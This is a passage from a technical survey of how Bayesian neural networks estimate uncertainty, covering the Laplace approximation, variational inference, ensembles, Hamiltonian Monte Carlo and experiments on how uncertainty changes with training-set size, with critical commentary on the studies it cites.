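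The posterior also has many peaks. Some are copies of one another, because swapping hidden units leaves the predictions unchanged. If the units apply tanh, an S-shaped function symmetric about zero, so does flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit. With four hidden units, each solution therefore has 4! × 2⁴ = 384 equivalent copies, and finding one of them is enough. But other peaks can fit the training data about equally well and predict differently elsewhere, and a method that misses those will make its forecasts too narrow.

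### The Laplace approximation

The oldest approximation to the posterior is a normal distribution centred on the weights of one trained network. *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992) uses a Bayesian treatment to put error bars on a network's weights and outputs, and *Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks* (Bishop, 1995) sets out the steps for regression.

Training comes first. With normal noise of variance σ² and a normal prior of variance σ₀² on each weight, minus the log-posterior is, up to a constant,

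E(θ) = Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ, θ))² / 2σ² + Σθⱼ² / 2σ₀²

where f is the network's output. This is ordinary least squares plus a penalty on large weights, which practitioners call weight decay. Minimizing E gives the most probable setting, θ̂. The next step is to compute the matrix A of second derivatives of E at θ̂, known as the Hessian, and treat E as exactly quadratic. The posterior is then normal with mean θ̂ and covariance A⁻¹. Finally, we treat the output as linear in the weights near θ̂, with slopes g(x), and the predictive variance becomes

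σ² + g(x)ᵀA⁻¹g(x).

This is the straight-line formula with slopes in place of features. Bishop applies it to 30 noisy points from a sine curve, using a network with four tanh units, and the error bars are wider where there are few points.

For the coin with a uniform prior, after 7 heads in 10 tosses, the method gives the chance of heads a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.145. The exact values are 0.667 and 0.131. After 10 heads in 10 tosses, the posterior peaks at the edge of the range, where its slope is not zero, so the method fails.

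The Laplace approximation captures how tightly the data constrains the weights around one peak of the posterior, including how errors in different weights are correlated. It misses all other peaks, and any feature of this peak that the curvature at the top does not show. The Hessian for a network with a million weights has 10¹² entries, so practitioners keep only its diagonal, a compressed version, or the part for the network's last layer. They can apply the method to a network that someone else has already trained.

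### MacKay's correction for classifiers

A two-class classifier computes a score a and turns it into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1+e⁻ᵃ). A score of 3 gives a probability of 0.95. If the weights are uncertain, so is the score, and the forecast should average the probability over the plausible scores.

That average has no closed form either, but there is a good approximation, which MacKay used in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks* (1992) to "moderate" the outputs of the most probable classifier. It replaces the logistic function with Φ(√(π/8) a), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z falls below z. Both curves have a slope of 1/4 at zero and nearly the same shape. If the score has mean a and variance s², the average of the new curve is the probability that Z is smaller than √(π/8) times a random score. The difference between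 the two quantities is itself normal, with variance 1 + πs²/8, so the average is Φ(√(π/8) a / √(1 + πs²/8)). Changing back to the logistic function gives a simple rule, which is to multiply the score by

(1 + πs²/8)^(−1/2)

before converting it to a probability.

With a = 3 and s² = 4, the factor is 0.62, so the score falls from 3 to 1.87 and the confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.87. Numerical integration gives a confidence of 0.870, and the rule gives 0.867. The factor is always positive, so the score keeps its sign and the predicted class doesn't change.

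### ReLU networks far from the data

The correction matters most at inputs far from the training data. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear in each. If we multiply an input by a growing factor, it eventually stays in one region, and from there the score grows in proportion to the distance. The confidence of an ordinary trained network therefore approaches 100% in almost every direction, as Hein and colleagues proved in 2019.

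Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that a normal distribution over the weights prevents this in classifiers with two classes. A model with score wx, where the single weight w has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, shows why. At x = 1 this is the example above, with a corrected confidence of 0.87. At x = 10 the plug-in score is 30, and the plug-in confidence differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹³. But the score's standard deviation has also grown tenfold, so the corrected score is only 2.39 and the corrected confidence is 0.92, where it stays almost constant as x increases further.

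Their theorem covers whole networks, and it still holds if only the last layer has a distribution over its weights. In that case, the limiting score is at most

‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8)

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the vector of mean weights and λ is the smallest variance that the distribution has in any direction.

The guarantee is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the one-weight model, confidence rose with distance, from 0.87 to 0.92, when ideally it would fall towards one half. For inputs far from zero, only the sign of w matters, so the exact limit is the probability that w is positive, which is 0.93. If the mean of w were five standard deviations above zero, the limit would be 0.9999997. More training data shrinks the standard deviation and raises the limit, even if none of that data lies near the distant input.

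In the experiments, the limit was much lower. Kristiadi and colleagues reduced each image classification task to the two classes hardest to tell apart, then tested the classifiers on 2,000 images of random noise with pixel values multiplied by 100.

| Training images | Test images, plug-in | Test images, last-layer Laplace | Noise, plug-in | Noise, last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.9% | 79.4% | 100% | 67.5% |
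| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 96.3% | 76.4% | 98.9% | 50.6% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 99.4% | 80.7% | 98.8% | 51.2% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 94.5% | 66.7% | 100% | 53.5% |

The figures are average confidences. They fell nearly to one half on noise, but they also fell by about 20 percentage points or more on ordinary test images, where the predicted classes and the accuracy stayed the same. The test also favored the method, because the prior variance controls how far confidence falls, and Kristiadi and colleagues chose it partly by requiring low confidence on random noise. With all ten digit classes, which the theorem does not cover, the last-layer version remained 99.9% confident on noise, while a version that covered every layer fell to 55.6%.

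*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), a second paper from the same group, addresses the remaining overconfidence. With finitely many features, the score's variance grows with the square of the distance from the data, so its standard deviation grows only as fast as the score itself. The paper adds a Gaussian process built from infinitely many ReLU features, whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. The corrected score then shrinks towards zero, and the confidence approaches one half. The Gaussian process can be added to a network that is already trained, without changing its predictions near the data. Adding it is a choice of prior, like the earlier choice between the fading bumps and the Gaussian process.

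### Variational inference

Variational inference turns the search for a posterior into an optimization problem. We pick a family of simple distributions q(θ) and look for the member with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the posterior. That divergence contains the unknown integral, but only as a constant, so we can minimize it by maximizing

E[log p(D|θ)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

with the average taken over q. The first term rewards settings that fit the data, and the second penalizes moving away from the prior. The usual family, called mean-field, gives every weight its own independent normal distribution. As Gillis and Trappenberg note, this doubles the number of quantities to learn, since each weight now needs a mean and a variance.

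Assuming independence can badly distort the widths of predictions. If the five measurements in the earlier straight-line example were at x = 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the line's height at x = 0 and its slope would be strongly correlated, because a steeper line through the same points must start lower. The exact posterior variances are 10.2σ² for the height and 0.1σ² for the slope, but the best independent normals have variances of σ²/5 and σ²/510. At x = 0, ten units from the centre of the data, the mean-field epistemic variance is 0.2σ² instead of the correct 10.2σ². At x = 10, in the middle of the data, it is 0.4σ² instead of 0.2σ². The approximate forecast is therefore narrower far from the data than among it, the opposite of the exact result.

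This happens because the divergence heavily penalizes a q that gives probability to settings the posterior rules out, but hardly penalizes one that leaves out plausible settings. The best q therefore fits inside the posterior, and if the posterior has several peaks, q usually covers only one. In the straight-line example, a Laplace approximation that keeps only the Hessian's diagonal gives the same wrong widths. Measuring x from the average input would fix the problem there by removing the link between height and slope, but a network's weights are linked in too many ways for such a simple fix.

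### Dropout and deep ensembles

Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on at prediction time. They run the same input through the network many times, with different units switched off each time, and treat the spread of the outputs as epistemic uncertainty. This needs only one trained network and no change to how it was trained.

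The spread of the predictions depends heavily on the dropout rate. Suppose 100 hidden units contribute equally to an output, and dropout removes each with probability one half and doubles the rest to compensate. The output's standard deviation is then 10% of its mean, and it stays at 10% even after a million training examples unless someone lowers the rate. An exact posterior would narrow as examples accumulated, provided the data determines the output.

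A *deep ensemble* consists of several networks trained separately on the same task from different random starting weights. Averaging their predictions covers several peaks of the posterior, which a single normal distribution cannot do, but it misses the spread around each peak and counts every network equally, however probable its peak is. If the model were a straight line with a single best fit, every member would find the same line, and the ensemble would show no uncertainty at x = 10 or at x = 0, even with only five data points. Networks in an ensemble disagree only because training from different starts ends in different places, and nothing in the method ensures that the size of their disagreement matches the spread of the posterior's predictions.

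### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

One can also try to sample weights from the posterior itself instead of fitting a simpler distribution to it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the negative log-posterior as a landscape and the current weights as the position of a particle on it. Each round gives the particle a random push and simulates its motion as it speeds up downhill and slows down uphill. The end point becomes the next sample if it passes a random test that corrects for the error of simulating in finite steps. Otherwise, the old position counts again. If the sampler runs for long enough, the samples follow the posterior, whatever its shape.

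Nobody can tell from the samples alone whether a run has been long enough, because they contain nothing from regions the particle never visited. The method is also extremely slow, since every step needs the gradient over the whole training set. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a related method, needs less computation per step because it estimates the gradient from a small batch of data. It adds noise to each step and leaves out the correcting test, so its samples come from a somewhat different distribution.

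### Near-exact sampling on real networks

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), a group at New York University and Google, ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 of Google's TPU chips to find out what the theory predicts for the kind of network used in practice. Their main test used a 20-layer image network and 40,960 training pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each sample took 70,248 steps and about an hour. Three independent runs, or chains, produced 720 usable samples in total and required more than 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 25,000 passes for a deep ensemble of 50 networks.

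They checked convergence by comparing the variation within each chain to the variation across chains. For 91% of the predicted probabilities on test images, the two nearly matched. Some individual weights differed greatly between chains, as one would expect if many weight settings give the same predictions. The chains still did not sample the posterior perfectly, since one chain's most probable label matched that of the other two chains combined on only 94% of test images.

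| Method | Accuracy, ordinary test images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Distance from the Monte Carlo forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% | 0.074 |
| Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 78.8% | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational | 86.5% | 75.4% | 0.136 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 0.190 |

The distance in the last column is half the sum of the absolute differences between two methods' class probabilities, averaged over ordinary test images. For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, it is the distance between one chain and the other two.

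On ordinary test images, the results favour averaging. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had the highest accuracy in this table and a higher log-likelihood than the deep ensemble, meaning that it gave more probability to the right labels. The same held on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on a set of film reviews. The single network was very overconfident, and so were many of the individual samples. On some pictures, a chain moved back and forth between giving the true label a probability near 1 and a probability near 0. The samples' average was much better calibrated, as it should be in theory, but it was slightly underconfident, and the ensemble and the variational method were closer to perfect calibration.

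The study also settled most of a dispute about whether the posterior of a Bayesian network needs adjusting. Wenzel and colleagues had reported in 2020 that networks predict better from a "cold" posterior, one raised to a power above one, than from the unmodified posterior. Cooling sharpens the posterior, whereas the tempering discussed earlier flattens it. Izmailov and colleagues reran that group's code and traced most of the effect to data augmentation, which adds shifted or mirrored copies of the training images. Cooling raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1% with augmentation, but lowered it from 86.9% to 85.2% without. Augmented copies are not independent observations, so the ordinary likelihood no longer describes the data.

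Surprisingly, the average of 720 samples did no better than one ordinary network and did six points worse than the ensemble on copies of the test images with 16 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog. Among the samplers that need less computation, some of those closest to the Monte Carlo forecast on ordinary images also lost the most accuracy on damaged ones. Researchers had often recommended Bayesian methods for this situation, and Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the good results of approximate methods there may have been a sign of poor approximation.

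### Weights that the data never touched

Two months later, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found the cause. Pictures in the MNIST set of handwritten digits have a black border, so some pixels are zero in every training image. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel always multiplies zero during training, so it has no effect on the likelihood. If its prior is independent of the other weights, its posterior is the same as its prior, however many digits the network has seen. Ordinary training with weight decay sets that weight to zero, the prior's most probable value, but each Monte Carlo sample gives it a random value from the prior. This difference doesn't affect predictions while the border is black. When noise makes the border pixels nonzero, the sampled networks multiply that noise by random weights and pass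 the result to the next layer.

In a linear model, these random contributions would average out, so the forecast would widen but its centre would stay where it was. A ReLU unit cuts off negative inputs, so the contributions no longer cancel. Suppose a hundred border pixels take the value 1 and their weights have a prior variance of 1/100, as in the paper's MNIST networks. Together, these pixels add a random input with a standard deviation of 1 to every hidden unit. A unit whose input would otherwise be zero now outputs 0.4 on average instead of zero.

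Izmailov and colleagues prove the same result for any direction in which the training inputs do not vary. Black pixels are the simplest case, and two pixels that always have equal brightness are another. Convolutional networks, which apply the same filter all over an image, have the problem when small patches of the training images do not vary in some direction. To test the explanation, the researchers added noise to MNIST digits along particular directions. The Bayesian average and the ordinary network coped about equally well with noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied most. Along the 50 in which they varied least, the ordinary network was barely affected, but the Bayesian average lost much of its accuracy.

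The loss of accuracy can be large. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 pictures, which a person can still recognize, the Bayesian average was right 44% of the time and an ordinary network 69%, although the Bayesian average had been about five points better on unaltered pictures. Very small training sets also leave many directions untested. With 50 training digits, the Bayesian average classified 53.4% of ordinary test digits correctly and the single network 66.4%. With 1,000 training digits, the two were equally accurate.

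The Bayesian average's forecasts should widen here, because its training data contained no bright borders. If they had widened by the right amount, the log-likelihood would have held up even as accuracy fell. But on the heavily damaged pictures it was much worse than the deep ensemble's, and for pixelation and one type of noise it was worse than a single network's. The problem is the prior, which treats a border pixel as no less likely to matter than one in the middle of the digit. The theorem that posterior variance equals squared error assumes that the truth looks like a draw from the prior, but a real digit's label does not depend on its border pixels in random ways.

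The same reasoning explains why deep ensembles did well. In each member, weight decay shrinks the weights on the untested directions to zero or close to it, whereas without it they would stay at their random starting values. The members' predictions therefore depend little, if at all, on those directions. This is a sensible assumption for images, but it means that the ensemble's accuracy on damaged images did not come from a better representation of uncertainty.

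Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that builds in the same guess. It gives the first-layer weights a covariance proportional to that of the training inputs, plus a small constant, so that directions with little variation get weights close to zero. This improved accuracy on most kinds of damage and brought the Bayesian average close to the ensemble in several tests, especially with added noise. But on pictures with altered contrast, the average still did worse than a single network, and for convolutional networks on MNIST the gain was small. The new prior also means that if a direction that barely varied in training later turns out to matter, the sampled networks will agree in ignoring it, so they will no longer signal uncertainty by disagreeing.

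### Sampling since 2021

Sampling has come to need much less computation since then. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that it now takes about as much as ordinary training, where older methods took 10 or 100 times more. The main change is that newer methods first train several networks in the usual way and then start a short chain from each, because a chain that starts from random weights spends most of its time reaching a good region. This covers different peaks, as an ensemble does, and also captures the spread around each peak, which an ensemble misses. On a small regression problem, a single chain of this kind matched an ensemble of 35 networks in less time.

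The results they collect for larger networks mostly agree with the 2021 findings on ordinary test data. For an image network with 11 million weights on CIFAR-10, sampling improved the average log-probability of the right label from −0.30 for a deep ensemble to −0.26, and accuracy from 90% to 91%. For a vision transformer with 22 million weights, the log-probability improved from −0.99 to −0.77 with no change in accuracy. In both cases, sampling mainly improved how probability was spread across the possible labels.

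Two further comparisons, with a 73-million-weight image network and a fine-tuned language model, also favour sampling but do not include an ensemble. Duffield and colleagues sampled 218 million of the language model's 8 billion weights. The score for telling unfamiliar text from familiar text rose from 0.80 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while the loss on English text got slightly worse, from 4.20 to 4.40. Sommer and Rügamer chose these examples to support their case for sampling, and they do not discuss the weakness on damaged images. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also a different task from classifying them correctly.

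They also concede that prediction is now the slow part. Every stored sample has to process every new input, so a forecast can take up to 1,000 times as long as one from a single network, even with the work spread over ten processors. They leave compressing many samples into a few informative ones for future research.

It is still uncertain whether the chains reach the whole posterior, and Sommer and Rügamer accept that no one can guarantee it for a large network. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested samplers across several data sets and types of network and found them reliable enough to be scientifically useful. But some chains stayed in one region for a long time before moving to another, and their records looked completely flat until they moved. The convergence checks of 2021 might not have caught this, because three chains that all miss the same region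 will agree with one another.

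## Experiments that vary the amount of training data

Researchers can check whether an approximate posterior's uncertainty changes in the expected direction as data is added, even though nobody can confirm that the approximation matches a large network's true posterior. They train the same network on growing subsets of a data set, keep the test inputs fixed, and measure epistemic uncertainty at each size as the mutual information averaged over the test set. Exact Bayesian updating lowers epistemic uncertainty on average, so this measure should normally fall as the training set grows.

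### Fitting a power law

Rosso and colleagues ran a wide range of these tests, on images, text and arithmetic. To each curve they fitted a power law, in which the uncertainty is proportional to

1/N^γ

for N training examples and an exponent γ estimated from the curve. In linear regression γ approaches 1, so four times as much data cuts the epistemic uncertainty to about a quarter. If γ were 0.2, four times as much data would leave 76% of the uncertainty, and halving it would take 32 times as much data.

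| Task and network | Method | Training data | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs, convolutional networks | Dropout, ensembles of 5 or 10, Monte Carlo sampling | 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of 50,000 images | Falls |
| ImageNet photographs at low resolution, vision transformer | Dropout | 250,000 to 1.2 million images | Falls |
| Addition modulo 97, small GPT-2 language model | Dropout | 5% to 90% of all problems | Falls, after very long training |
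| Two interlocking crescents of points, small network | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 100 to 1 million points | Falls |
| CIFAR-10, sharpness-aware training | Dropout | Growing subsets | Rises |
| Pairs of questions, fine-tuned Phi-2 language model | Laplace approximation | Growing subsets | Flat |

Uncertainty also fell as the training set grew when networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 images classified corrupted ones. The exponents differed between methods and networks, and Rosso and colleagues write that these exponents vary unpredictably with design choices. According to their workshop poster, uncertainty fell fastest in deep ensembles.

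The exponent did approach 1 in one group of tests, which applied a Laplace approximation to a small network on the crescents. It did so for every prior tested, with precisions from 0.001 to 1. The formula makes this likely, because each training example adds its own term to the precision matrix, as in the straight-line model.

A reliable power law would let researchers predict how much data they need. On the crescents, a curve fitted using training sets of at most a few thousand points predicted the epistemic uncertainty at a million points well. Rosso and colleagues also argue from their results that Bayesian methods are useful even when data is plentiful, because large data sets typically still leave a non-negligible amount of epistemic uncertainty.

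The evidence for that claim is uneven. The CIFAR experiments use four subset sizes between 12,500 and 50,000 images, and so few sizes over so narrow a range can't distinguish a power law from many other smooth curves, including ones that soon level off. The ImageNet test uses much larger training sets but relies on dropout. At a fixed dropout rate, a network's predictions can keep varying however much data it has seen, so some of the uncertainty left at 1.2 million images may come from the method.

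Hamiltonian Monte Carlo avoids that problem, and an engineering study that used it also found that uncertainty narrowed with more data. In *Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring with Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cho, Yu and colleagues (2025) used data from earlier bending tests on carbon-fibre plates with cracks of different lengths to train a network to reconstruct the strain across a plate from 12 gauges. They increased the training data from 300 to 900 samples per experiment, in steps of 200. For a plate with a 12 mm crack, the median epistemic uncertainty fell as the data grew, while the areas of high uncertainty stayed much the same. The absolute widths are less informative because the researchers divided the estimated noise level by 20 before sampling, which has the same effect on the posterior as counting every measurement 400 times.

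*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) compares networks with an oracle that supplies the correct class probabilities, so the divergence between oracle and network is the network's actual error. This error kept shrinking as a power law even after the total loss had levelled off. But for MobileNet, a compact image network, the error rose between about 2,000 and 10,000 training images before falling again. A temporary rise in measured uncertainty could therefore be accurate, if the network also got worse.

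### Same data, different training

Sharpness-aware minimization looks for weights that keep the loss low even when they change slightly. When Rosso and colleagues trained image networks this way, with dropout, epistemic uncertainty rose as the training set grew. The paper reports this for CIFAR-10 and the poster for CIFAR-100. The researchers suggest that more data makes the loss surface more sharply curved, which pushes the method towards flat regions where the weights represent a wider variety of functions.

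This result is a problem for a Bayesian reading of the measurements, whatever the mechanism. The exact posterior depends only on the prior, the likelihood and the data, so if changing the optimizer reverses the trend from narrowing to widening, at least one of the two curves does not follow the posterior.

The vision transformer results raise the same doubt. On CIFAR-10, the model's uncertainty changed quite differently during training when the learning rate was fixed than when it gradually fell. On the arithmetic task, the clearer patterns appeared only after long training, and the reported curves come from 10,000 passes through the data. Even then, uncertainty rose slightly with the largest training set.

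For Phi-2, the researchers used LoRA, which leaves the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights. They applied the Laplace approximation only to the added weights. Uncertainty stayed flat regardless of the amount of fine-tuning data, both on the question pairs and on ARC, a set of science questions. Rosso and colleagues think the model had already learned most of what it could from its enormous pretraining data set. That explanation seems incomplete, because the added weights saw none of the pretraining data. A posterior over them should still narrow as fine-tuning examples accumulate, unless these weights hardly affect the predictions.

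Another possibility is that all the plausible settings of the added weights stay close to a single pretrained model. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) trained language models that shared the first part of their training and then continued separately. Models that separated later disagreed less. The researchers infer that ensembles made by LoRA fine-tuning miss much of the disagreement between models trained separately from the start. If so, uncertainty could stay flat during fine-tuning even when the model still had more to learn.

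### Very small training sets

Rosso and colleagues' smallest CIFAR-10 subset had 12,500 images, so their results don't show what happens when data is really scarce. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ensembles of ten convolutional networks on much smaller subsets. Epistemic uncertainty fell with more data above about a thousand images, as expected, but rose with more data below that, so the networks trained on the fewest images disagreed least.

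With large training sets, the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was clearly higher for test images it got wrong than for those it got right. That difference nearly vanished with small training sets, so epistemic uncertainty was little help in identifying mistakes.

Fellaji and Pennerath then varied the size of the network as well. They used ordinary networks with two hidden layers, either in ensembles of ten or with dropout. On MNIST digits, uncertainty fell with more data at every network size. It also fell as the networks grew, although they had expected more weights to allow more disagreement between predictions. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty rose and fell as the amount of data or the network size increased. They had expected it to peak for large networks with little data, but it was low there, and they call this region the "hole". The larger networks were also more accurate, so ordinary overfitting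 does not explain their low uncertainty.

The hole makes epistemic uncertainty less reliable for one of its common uses, detecting out-of-distribution inputs. When large networks were trained on plenty of CIFAR-10 data, their uncertainty worked well for detecting photographs of house numbers, which were unfamiliar inputs. When large networks were trained on little data, their uncertainty was higher for CIFAR-10 images than for house numbers, so a detector based on it did worse than guessing. The same happened with small networks trained on a lot of data, which Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain. For networks trained on MNIST, the unfamiliar inputs were pictures of clothing. Uncertainty stayed higher for clothing than for digits throughout, but the gap shrank as the networks in the ensemble grew.

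The two-layer networks all trained for a fixed number of passes through their data, 100 on MNIST and 200 on CIFAR-10. With a constant batch size, a network trained on 500 images takes a hundredth as many steps as one trained on 50,000. The experiment therefore changes the length of training along with the amount of data. Training strongly affected Rosso and colleagues' curves, so some of the hole could come from the difference in training length.

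### Making networks disagree on purpose

In a follow-up, Fellaji and colleagues tested the two expectations, that uncertainty should fall with each larger training set and rise with each larger network. The training sets ranged from 0.5% to 100% of the available examples, and each contained all the smaller ones. The largest network had 2,048 and 1,024 units in its two hidden layers, sixteen times as many as the smallest. For CIFAR-10, the inputs were features from a pretrained image network instead of raw pixels.

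They also proposed a remedy, which they call the conflictual loss. In a problem with ten classes, the ensemble has ten networks, and each slightly favours a different class. The network assigned to class c minimizes

−Σ [log P(y|x, θ) + 0.05 log P(c|x, θ)]

where the sum runs over the training examples and y is the true label of x. The extra term has the effect of adding one fake example of class c for every twenty real ones. When data is scarce, these preferences should keep the networks from all making the same prediction.

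The first three columns of figures give the share of steps that went in the expected direction. The last column gives the average score for using epistemic uncertainty to tell house numbers from CIFAR-10 pictures, where 50% is chance.

| Method | More data, less uncertainty: MNIST | More data, less uncertainty: CIFAR-10 | Larger network, more uncertainty: CIFAR-10 | Detection score: CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
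| Dropout | 100% | 77% | 12% | 69% |
| Dropout with label smoothing | 78% | 38% | 0% | 63% |
| Evidential network | 92% | 92% | 6% | 70% |
| Deep ensemble | 100% | 42% | 15% | 69% |
| Conflictual ensemble | 100% | 98% | 100% | 74% |

An evidential network is a single network that outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities. Label smoothing trains a network on slightly less certain labels, which pulls all its predictions towards equal probabilities.

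The conflictual loss produced the expected trends, but it did not improve every use of the uncertainty. Averaged over all data and network sizes, the conflictual ensemble was about as accurate as the ordinary one, at 61.8% against 61.6% on CIFAR-10. It was better calibrated on CIFAR-10 but slightly worse on MNIST. The ordinary ensemble was better at detecting its own mistakes on all three data sets, with the largest gap on house numbers, where it scored 83% against 78%.

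It also differs from a prior because a prior's influence fades as data accumulates, while the number of fake examples here grows in proportion to the number of real ones. With unlimited data and a perfectly clear image, the network assigned to a wrong class would still give that class a probability of 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%. Ten such networks would have a mutual information of 0.14 bits, although there would be nothing left to learn. The loss therefore sets a minimum for the uncertainty, even though the uncertainty can fall at nearly every step of the experiment.

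### Averaging that hides disagreement

Adding more networks to an ensemble can make its uncertainty seem to disappear. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) groups networks into small ensembles, averages the predictions within each group, and measures how much the group averages differ. Suppose half of all trained networks give an image a 90% chance of being a cat, and the other half give it 10%. The individual predictions then have a standard deviation of 0.4. If we average random groups of 64 networks, the group averages cluster around 50% with a standard deviation of only 0.05, even though the individual predictions vary as much as before.

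The total mutual information is the disagreement between groups plus the average disagreement within them. Enlarging the groups moves disagreement from between the groups to within them, so it seems to disappear to someone who measures only the disagreement between groups.

Kirsch fits ten groups of networks to four noisy points from a sine curve between −5 and 5. Each network has 64 hidden units, and the groups range in size from one network to 64. As the groups grow, the measured epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero everywhere, including in the gaps between points. The four points stay the same throughout, so none of this narrowing reflects learning. Groups of random forests, which average many decision trees, show the same effect.

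In a larger test, Kirsch grouped 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in different ways, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups got larger, the measured uncertainty about unfamiliar images of house numbers collapsed, and detection of those images slowly got worse.

Kirsch suggests that something similar happens inside a single wide network. If its many units act like members of an ensemble and the later layers average them, several wide networks behave like several large ensembles, which would explain why wider networks disagree less. In ensembles of ten networks trained on MNIST, mutual information fell as the networks got wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. Detection of clothing pictures still improved slightly, because detection depends on which inputs get higher uncertainty, not on the overall level of uncertainty.

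To look for the hidden ensemble, Kirsch trained ten masks for one wide MNIST network, each keeping a different part of its weights. The ten partial networks had almost as much mutual information as ten separately trained networks of the same width. In pretrained image networks, Kirsch removed the step that averages over different parts of the picture and treated each part's prediction as a separate ensemble member. The results were mixed. For one family of networks, the new uncertainty measure worked better for choosing which predictions to withhold, but calibration got worse.

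These experiments show that a wide network contains parts that can disagree but not, as Kirsch says, that averaging over those parts causes separately trained networks to agree. Since the masks were trained to differ, some of the disagreement may come from the search for masks. Kirsch also points, more speculatively, to a theory in which infinitely wide networks all learn the same function. This holds only if their starting outputs are zero or identical. Otherwise, the random function each network starts with still affects its predictions away from the data, and the networks disagree there.

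### Wider weights, narrower predictions

A network's predictions can also narrow while its weights become less certain. In *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a graph network, which treats a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, to predict how molecules divide between octanol and water. Only the last layer was Bayesian, with an independent normal distribution for each of its 64 weights. As they increased the training data from 1% to 20% of the full training set (roughly 110 to 2,200 molecules), the average standard deviation of these weights grew from 0.05 to 0.11, while the prediction errors and the predictive uncertainty fell. They found the same pattern for five other molecular properties.

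The explanation lies in the features that the earlier layers pass to the last one. If feature i has the value zᵢ and its weight has standard deviation σᵢ, the weights contribute a predictive variance of

Σ zᵢ²σᵢ².

If two features both equal 1 and their weights each have a standard deviation of 0.05, the variance is 0.005. Suppose that after more training data the features are 1 and 0.1, and the standard deviations are 0.02 and 0.2. The average standard deviation rises from 0.05 to 0.11, but the variance drops to 0.0008 because the prediction depends mainly on the feature whose weight is well determined.

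Choi and colleagues found that more data shifted the features in this direction. Penalties that interfered with the shift raised predictive uncertainty and lowered accuracy, but they also changed the size and number of active features, so the researchers don't treat the shift as the only cause. When they rewarded the shift instead, predictive uncertainty fell with no loss of accuracy and depended more strongly on the amount of nearby training data.

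They also say their result does not refute the theory of narrowing posteriors, which concerns an exact posterior over a model fixed in advance. Here the posterior is approximate, and its features change with the data. Even an exact posterior could show part of the pattern, since a weight whose feature is always close to zero, such as a weight on one of MNIST's black border pixels, keeps its prior width. The average width of the weights is therefore a poor guide when many of them hardly affect the predictions.

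### Weighing the explanations

Fellaji and colleagues attribute the unexpected trends with training set size to a poor approximation of the posterior. A prior that doesn't match the world could also cause them, because the training labels are real, not drawn from the model's own predictions. Averaging over many test images, as the experiment does, doesn't remove this possibility.

Poor approximation of the posterior is still the best-supported explanation, because uncertainty behaved differently in tests that changed only the training method. These tests used sharpness-aware minimization or a different learning-rate schedule, neither of which should affect an exact posterior. The two tests with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which approximates the posterior more closely, both found that uncertainty narrowed with more data, although neither used a large network.

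Hidden averaging inside wide networks may explain why large networks disagree less than small ones, but it doesn't explain why, below a thousand images, uncertainty rose with more data even though the width stayed the same.

Some of that rise may come from the measure itself. Mutual information is small when every network has low confidence, even if they favor different classes. Two networks that each give 60% to opposite classes have a mutual information of 0.03 bits. If more training raises each network's confidence in the same class to 95%, the mutual information rises to 0.71 bits. Networks trained on very few images, or for very few steps, could start with low confidence and become confident before their predictions agree. The results for label smoothing fit this explanation, since it lowers every network's confidence and did worst in the tests with growing data. Fellaji and Pennerath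 call for studying epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty together, but a direct test of this explanation would also need to hold the number of training steps constant.

There is weaker support for expecting larger networks to be more uncertain than for expecting more data to reduce uncertainty. In linear regression with a fixed prior on each weight, extra features do add uncertainty. For mutual information in general, Fellaji and colleagues can prove only that a larger model has more of it than its smaller versions on average, and they concede that this implies little about any particular pair of models. A larger network may also represent the true process better and so have less to be uncertain about. The conflictual ensemble's perfect score on this test therefore doesn't show that its uncertainty is more accurate. Still, disagreement should not vanish completely as networks get wider, because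 the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network is a Gaussian process, which stays uncertain away from its data.

### A correct slope with the wrong width

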